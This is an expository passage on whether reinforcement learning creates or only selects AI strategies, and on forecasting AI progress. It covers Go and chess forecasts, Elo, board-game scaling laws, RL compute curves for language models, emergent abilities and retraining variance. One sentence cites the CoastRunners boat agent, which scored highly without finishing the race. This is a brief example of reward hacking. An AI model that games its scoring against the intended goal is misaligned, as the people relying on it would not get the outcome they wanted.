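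To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to AIME problems from 2024 that it solved less than 5% of the time. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one answer with sound reasoning. The base models also caught up in coding, where an answer had to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing therefore cannot explain the general pattern, though it could account for a small lead.

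In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed a measure called CoT-pass@k, which counts an answer only if the final result is correct and the reasoning is sound. Another language model judges the reasoning, because reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested such judges on 720 correct solutions by changing one number in the middle of each and leaving the final answer alone. The judge from the original study approved 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the unaltered ones. Two larger judges also approved both versions equally often. A strict reader might accept a solution with one wrong number as a slip, but a judge that doesn't notice the error cannot establish that the reasoning is sound.

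Even a perfect version of pass@k would measure only how many problems a model solves, without identifying its strategies. Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so a base model that catches up may never have used the trained model's method. A trained model that falls behind at large k may also have learned something useful while losing variety. The last column of the table supports this possibility. When the base model used the trained model's choices at a few positions, it solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did. It also outperformed the unaided base model by about as much, though that difference was less certain statistically.

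### A result that would settle the dispute

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model could produce almost any text. Whether a strategy is new is therefore a meaningful question only with a stated limit on attempts. A natural limit is the number of answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. If the base model cannot find a strategy in that many attempts and the trained model uses it routinely, the training has done more than make an available strategy more frequent.

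The researchers would also need to know all of the model's earlier training data and be able to check every step of the task. That rules out OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Experiments with Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language meet both conditions, but the length limit makes their results harder to interpret.

A better test could build on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task. Researchers could train a model from scratch on forward reasoning alone, allow it long answers, and continue reinforcement learning for much longer than 1,000 steps. If the model began to reason backwards, and the base model had not done so in as many attempts, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had created the strategy. If many long runs with varied problems only made the model better at forward reasoning, the selection view would be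 much harder to reject.

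## Forecasts and scaling measurements: what could have been predicted

Whether people could have predicted a strategy is separate from whether it was new, since even a centuries-old strategy can surprise a model's developers. Forecasts about a learning system can cover when it will reach some level, how strong it will be after a given amount of computation, or which strategies it will use. People have predicted strength best, at least within a single game or training method. Their record on dates is mixed, and they have rarely named a particular strategy in advance.

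### Forecasts for Go, chess and protein structure

AlphaGo's developers wrote that experts had thought its victory "at least a decade away", without naming any. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had said something close to this in May 2014. When a journalist asked him when a machine would win without a handicap, he answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional, 17 months later. In June 2012, winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, had voted on when computers would master Go, choosing from ten answers. As a group, they reportedly did worse than random guessing.

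In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, also suggested that it would take about ten years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* gives 2017 as a reasonable date for play at the level of the best humans, so Hsu's date was almost exactly right. He was wrong about the method, however. He favoured the kind of search that had worked in chess and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) came closer on the method, suggesting in IEEE Spectrum that programs might use randomness to master Go.

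The table also includes two older forecasts, one by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell and one by the astrophysicist Piet Hut, as well as Mohammed AlQuraishi's forecast for the protein-structure test CASP.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about 29 years late |
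| 1997 | Hut | Computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | They needed about 20 |
| 2007 | Hsu | Computers will match the best Go players in about ten years | Correct to within about a year |
| 2014 | Coulom | A program may win at Go without a handicap in ten years | AlphaGo did so in 17 months |
| After CASP13 (2018) | AlQuraishi | The median CASP score will be between 70 and 90 by 2022 | AlphaFold 2 scored 92.4 in 2020 |

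These rows are not a fair sample. People tend to quote old forecasts that turned out badly wrong or strikingly right, and a different selection could make experts look consistently too cautious or too bold. Nobody seems to have surveyed Go experts rigorously before AlphaGo, and some AI researchers said publicly before its first win that Coulom was too pessimistic. Simon and Newell overestimated machines, so experts do not always underestimate them.

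When a program reaches a milestone also depends on how much someone decides to spend. Coulom knew what a few programmers could do with the methods of 2014, but he may not have expected a large company to put a team of researchers and a lot of hardware into the problem. Slow progress in the past was another reason for caution. AI Impacts reports that Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987, so they took about 30 years to get from that level to the top human level.

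Panels that record many people's forecasts in advance avoid much of the selection problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is stronger evidence of underestimation than a few remarks about Go, but it covers only questions for which some results are in. The experts could still prove too optimistic about more distant achievements.

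### What an Elo rating predicts

An Elo rating turns past results into a forecast of future ones. If players A and B have ratings r₁ and r₂, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Only the gap between the ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction.

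AI Impacts uses similar reasoning to support its date of 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, a gap of about 360 Elo points. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version should win more than half of its games against him.

This argument assumes that a lead over one opponent carries over to others. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) calls this assumption the central limitation of the Elo system and gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where ratings provide no information. The adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs shows that the assumption can also fail badly in Go.

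### Computation and strength in board games

Jones studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect their own two sides of the board. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could make the problem gradually harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games against each other. An existing program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the rating scale at 0.

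Between random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training was about

510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board. Each extra row and column costs 430 points. To win them back, a developer needs 10^(430/510), or about seven times, as much computation. For perfect play on the 9 by 9 board, the formula gives roughly 10¹⁶ operations.

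Jones then fitted the same kind of formula to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the results on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the errors shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. The fit did not use results from the larger boards, but Jones had already trained those networks, so this was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. If the trend continued, an 11 by 11 board would need about 49 times as much computation as the 9 by 9 board.

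Doubling the computation adds about 150 points, which makes the expected score about 70%. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and points out that a simple game would give the same figure. In that game, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps Hex programs have a pool of strategies that grows with computation, and the player with the better strategy wins. Jones treats the agreement between the two figures as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

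Performance also improved predictably with more search during play. For a given rating, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to the performance of one of Jones's networks at different search sizes and reported that the curve extrapolated accurately to larger searches.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after placing each piece and try to line up five. They trained every combination of settings six times, from different random starting points. In both games, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of computation or network size until the programs approached perfect play.

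A straight line of this kind means that a player with X times as much computation as its opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + X^(−α))

where α is a constant measured for each game. The table shows the effect of doubling.

| Game | What doubles | α | Expected score against the smaller player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training computation | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four | Training computation | 0.55 | 59% |
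| Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 59% |
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 65% |
| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 65% |

The figures for Connect Four and Pentago are nearly identical, although Pentago offers up to 288 moves at a turn and Connect Four at most seven. The figure for Hex is much higher. Using it to predict Connect Four would give a score of 95% for ten times the computation, but the measured trend gives 78%. Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex differs. The games are different, and Jones varied the networks' depth and width together, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

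Their two trends together imply that the best network size for a given computing budget should grow as the budget to the power of 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63. Training the strongest player with ten times the computation therefore needs a network about four times as large. A line with this slope fitted their best players well.

When Neumann and Gros extended that line to the training budgets of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the networks DeepMind had used were far smaller than the line predicted. Either DeepMind should have used networks up to 100 times larger, or the line does not apply to Go and chess. Neumann and Gros do not favor either explanation. Both programs improved very little late in training, which would be consistent with networks that were too small. But Go and chess have larger boards than the games they studied, and DeepMind used a different type of network, so the line may not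 apply.

### When larger networks play worse

A trend can also reverse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, repeated the experiment with checkers and Oware, an African game in which players move seeds around a board of small pits. Strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell as networks grew larger. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached the limit of perfect play.

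Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to how often each position appears in training. In Connect Four, games branch out from the same opening position, so early positions are common and late ones rare. Checkers and Oware games also branch out, but captures leave few pieces on the board, so many games converge on the same endings. Some of these endings are among the most common positions in the training data. The larger networks evaluated them more accurately but evaluated early positions less accurately, although early positions matter more for winning.

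Anyone who had extended the trend from the smaller networks would have expected larger ones to play better, but they played worse. The unusual number of common endings might have been a warning sign, but the evidence for this comes from only four games, two where performance declined and two where it did not.

### Predicting the training of language models

For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of the training data. A share cannot exceed 1, so they used a curve that levels off:

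R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the model's score at the start, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of its gain when C is three times M.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). DeepSeek reported the same number of GPU-hours for R1-Zero, on older processors. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the scores in the second half of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score up to 45,000.

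These are good predictions, but only over short ranges. The first covers a doubling of computation and the second slightly less than a tripling, whereas Jones's data on Hex spanned several orders of magnitude. Khatri and colleagues also left out the first 1,500 hours of each run, because including them made the fit less stable.

The curve applies to a fixed model, dataset and training method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the final step of the network's calculation raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which no curve fitted before the change could have predicted. Three repeated runs of the final method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the improvement was much larger than the normal variation.

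Comparing early scores can also mislead a developer. Training with small batches of problems scored better at first, but training with larger batches overtook it and had a higher ceiling. Allowing longer answers likewise lowered scores at first but raised the ceiling. Small-batch training also stopped improving on other mathematics tests while its score on the held-out problems continued to rise, so a forecast that is correct for one set of problems can be wrong for another.

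Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also found that the reliability of fitted curves depended on the training data and the subject tested. They trained two base models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

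In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described how hard it is to forecast a language model's specific abilities. The average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, but a specific ability can appear suddenly. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The loss curve did not show when this jump would happen.

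Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then correct with probability p⁴. If p rises from about 53% to 95%, less than doubling, the score for complete answers rises tenfold, from 8% to 80%.

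The objection is convincing for addition, and it suggests that forecasters can usefully track a measure that changes before the final score does. They still need to know which measure to track and how it relates to the final score. An answer with only three correct digits is also no use to someone who needs the right sum, so for that person the ability does arrive late and quickly.

Even a sensible measure can hide jumps if it is an average. If a model acquires each of 1,000 skills suddenly, but at different times, its average score rises smoothly. One theory of language models explains smooth scaling this way and assumes that a model learns the most common skills first. Neumann and Gros tested the theory on AlphaZero-style programs. Their Connect Four networks predicted results best in the most common positions, which come early in the game and are the hardest for a conventional program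 to solve. But the errors grew gradually from common positions to rare ones, without the sharp boundary that the theory assumes. Neumann and Gros suggest that board positions are not separate skills, since learning about one helps with others.

Before the Hex experiment, Jones wondered whether a sudden insight would cause a spike in the ratings, but found no spike. The programs' play could still have changed suddenly, because a rating averages over whole games. McGrath and colleagues found such a change in AlphaZero's chess. When White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 possible replies. AlphaZero's policy at first gave the four standard replies a combined probability of 20%, but this rose to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000 of a million training steps.

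### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

In the 2008 essays *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, explained how a person can confidently predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. He imagined playing chess against Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky could not predict every move Kasparov would make, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Kasparov. But he could still be almost certain that Kasparov would win.

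Uncertainty about a skilled player's moves differs from uncertainty about random moves. Suppose Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and another player picks moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky would find each player's next move equally hard to predict, but he would expect Kasparov to win and the random player to lose, because believing that Kasparov plays well means expecting his moves to lead to a win.

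An Elo rating is a forecast of the same kind. In March 2016, someone who knew AlphaGo's true rating could have predicted with some confidence that it would beat Lee Sedol, but the rating would not have helped them predict the shoulder hit at move 37. They could still have expected some surprising moves, because a player much stronger than the experts must sometimes choose differently from them.

The argument does not hold for every individual move. Weaker players correctly predict many of a strong player's moves, for instance when only one move avoids losing a piece, but they cannot predict the moves that give the strong player the advantage.

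The prediction of success also applies only to the objective the system pursues. A person who knew the scoring rules of the boat-racing game CoastRunners could have expected a well-trained agent to get a high score. Expecting it to finish the race would also have required assuming that finishing was a good way to score, which was false.

### Training the same system again

If particular strategies depend on chance events in training, even a perfect theory of the game could not predict them. Developers can measure this dependence by training the same system several times. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero repeatedly and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black traditionally moves a pawn to a6 to challenge the bishop. In the Berlin defence, Black moves the other knight to f6 instead. The table gives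 the policy's probability for each reply, before any search, after a million training steps.

| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 | Bishop to c5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The four runs each settled firmly on a reply, two on one reply and two on the other. McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in quality between the replies, which probably explains the split. When two moves are about equally good, the training loop can turn a small early advantage for either one into a firm preference.

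Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior, until Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, used it at the highest level. The two runs that preferred it did so soon after learning the basics of the game.

AlphaZero also narrowed its range of first moves over time, while human players widened theirs. Before 1800, nearly all recorded games began with the same king's pawn move, and players slowly added alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and dropped most of them. In the three runs that McGrath and colleagues measured, its final choices were as varied as a random pick among about seven or eight equally likely moves. A forecaster could have found many of AlphaZero's eventual openings in the history of human chess, but not how AlphaZero arrived at them.

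Four runs are also too few to show everything that training might produce. Even if half of all runs ended with a third reply, four runs would miss it about 6% of the time. The 20 runs at Electronic Arts all ended with one of two shots in the ice hockey game. With that many runs, a third outcome that occurred more than about 14% of the time would probably have turned up at least once.

Nobody has published a comparable set of runs for AlphaGo, so it is unknown whether a second AlphaGo would have played the shoulder hit at move 37. Bailey distinguishes retraining the program from rerunning it. If DeepMind had retrained AlphaGo, chance events in self-play might have led it to evaluate the move differently. If DeepMind had rerun the same trained program from the same position, the value network would have been identical and only the search would have varied, mainly through the random playouts,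 so the same move would have been much more likely.

A retrained AlphaGo would almost certainly not have reached that position in a real game, because the position depended on 36 earlier moves by two players. A fair test would instead show the position to several retrained versions. KataGo prefers the same shoulder hit after one more exchange of moves, which suggests that the idea was likely to recur, even if the exact move was not.

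### Strategies that training finds again

Other strategies are much easier to foresee. Many of the Go corner sequences and chess openings that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rediscovered were already in textbooks, so a forecaster could have named them in advance.

The prisoner's dilemma, which Dharna and colleagues include in their collection, is a simpler case. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does.

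Repeating the game changes this. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous choice. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who always cooperates gets 30. Theorists had known since around 1980 that tit-for-tat does well in repeated games.

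When Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained two ordinary reinforcement learning agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both learned to defect every time. Each agent improved its own choices without accounting for their effect on what the other learned. In 2018, the researchers introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent uses a model of its opponent to estimate how its own behaviour will change the opponent's next update. The LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers.

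A forecaster had to know both the game and which strategies each training method could find. Tit-for-tat would have been an obvious guess for a strategy LOLA might find. The ordinary agents never found it, even though it was just as good a strategy for them. Similarly, the language models that learned only forward reasoning never found the backward method, which would have earned them more reward.

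The base model can also help predict which strategies a language model will use after training. Cheng and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model in which a system chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In it, training removes the strategies that work less well on the training problems and keeps the rest in the same proportions as in the base model. Suppose a base model uses three strategies in 60%, 30% and 10% of its answers, and only the last two work on the training problems. After training, it would use those two 75% and 25% of the time. If a new problem needs the strategy that training removed, the trained model will do worse on it than the base model.

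They also compared real answers from Qwen before and after training, sampling 16 from each version for each of 240 questions. Another language model described and grouped the strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and 87% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem about finding patterns in text, however, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster.

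A larger sample would probably have revealed some of the missing 13%, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Some of the base model's later answers would have used strategies absent from the first 16, so training did not necessarily cause every difference. Developers could sample the base model thousands of times before training and record the strategies they expect to become common, then check this forecast afterwards.
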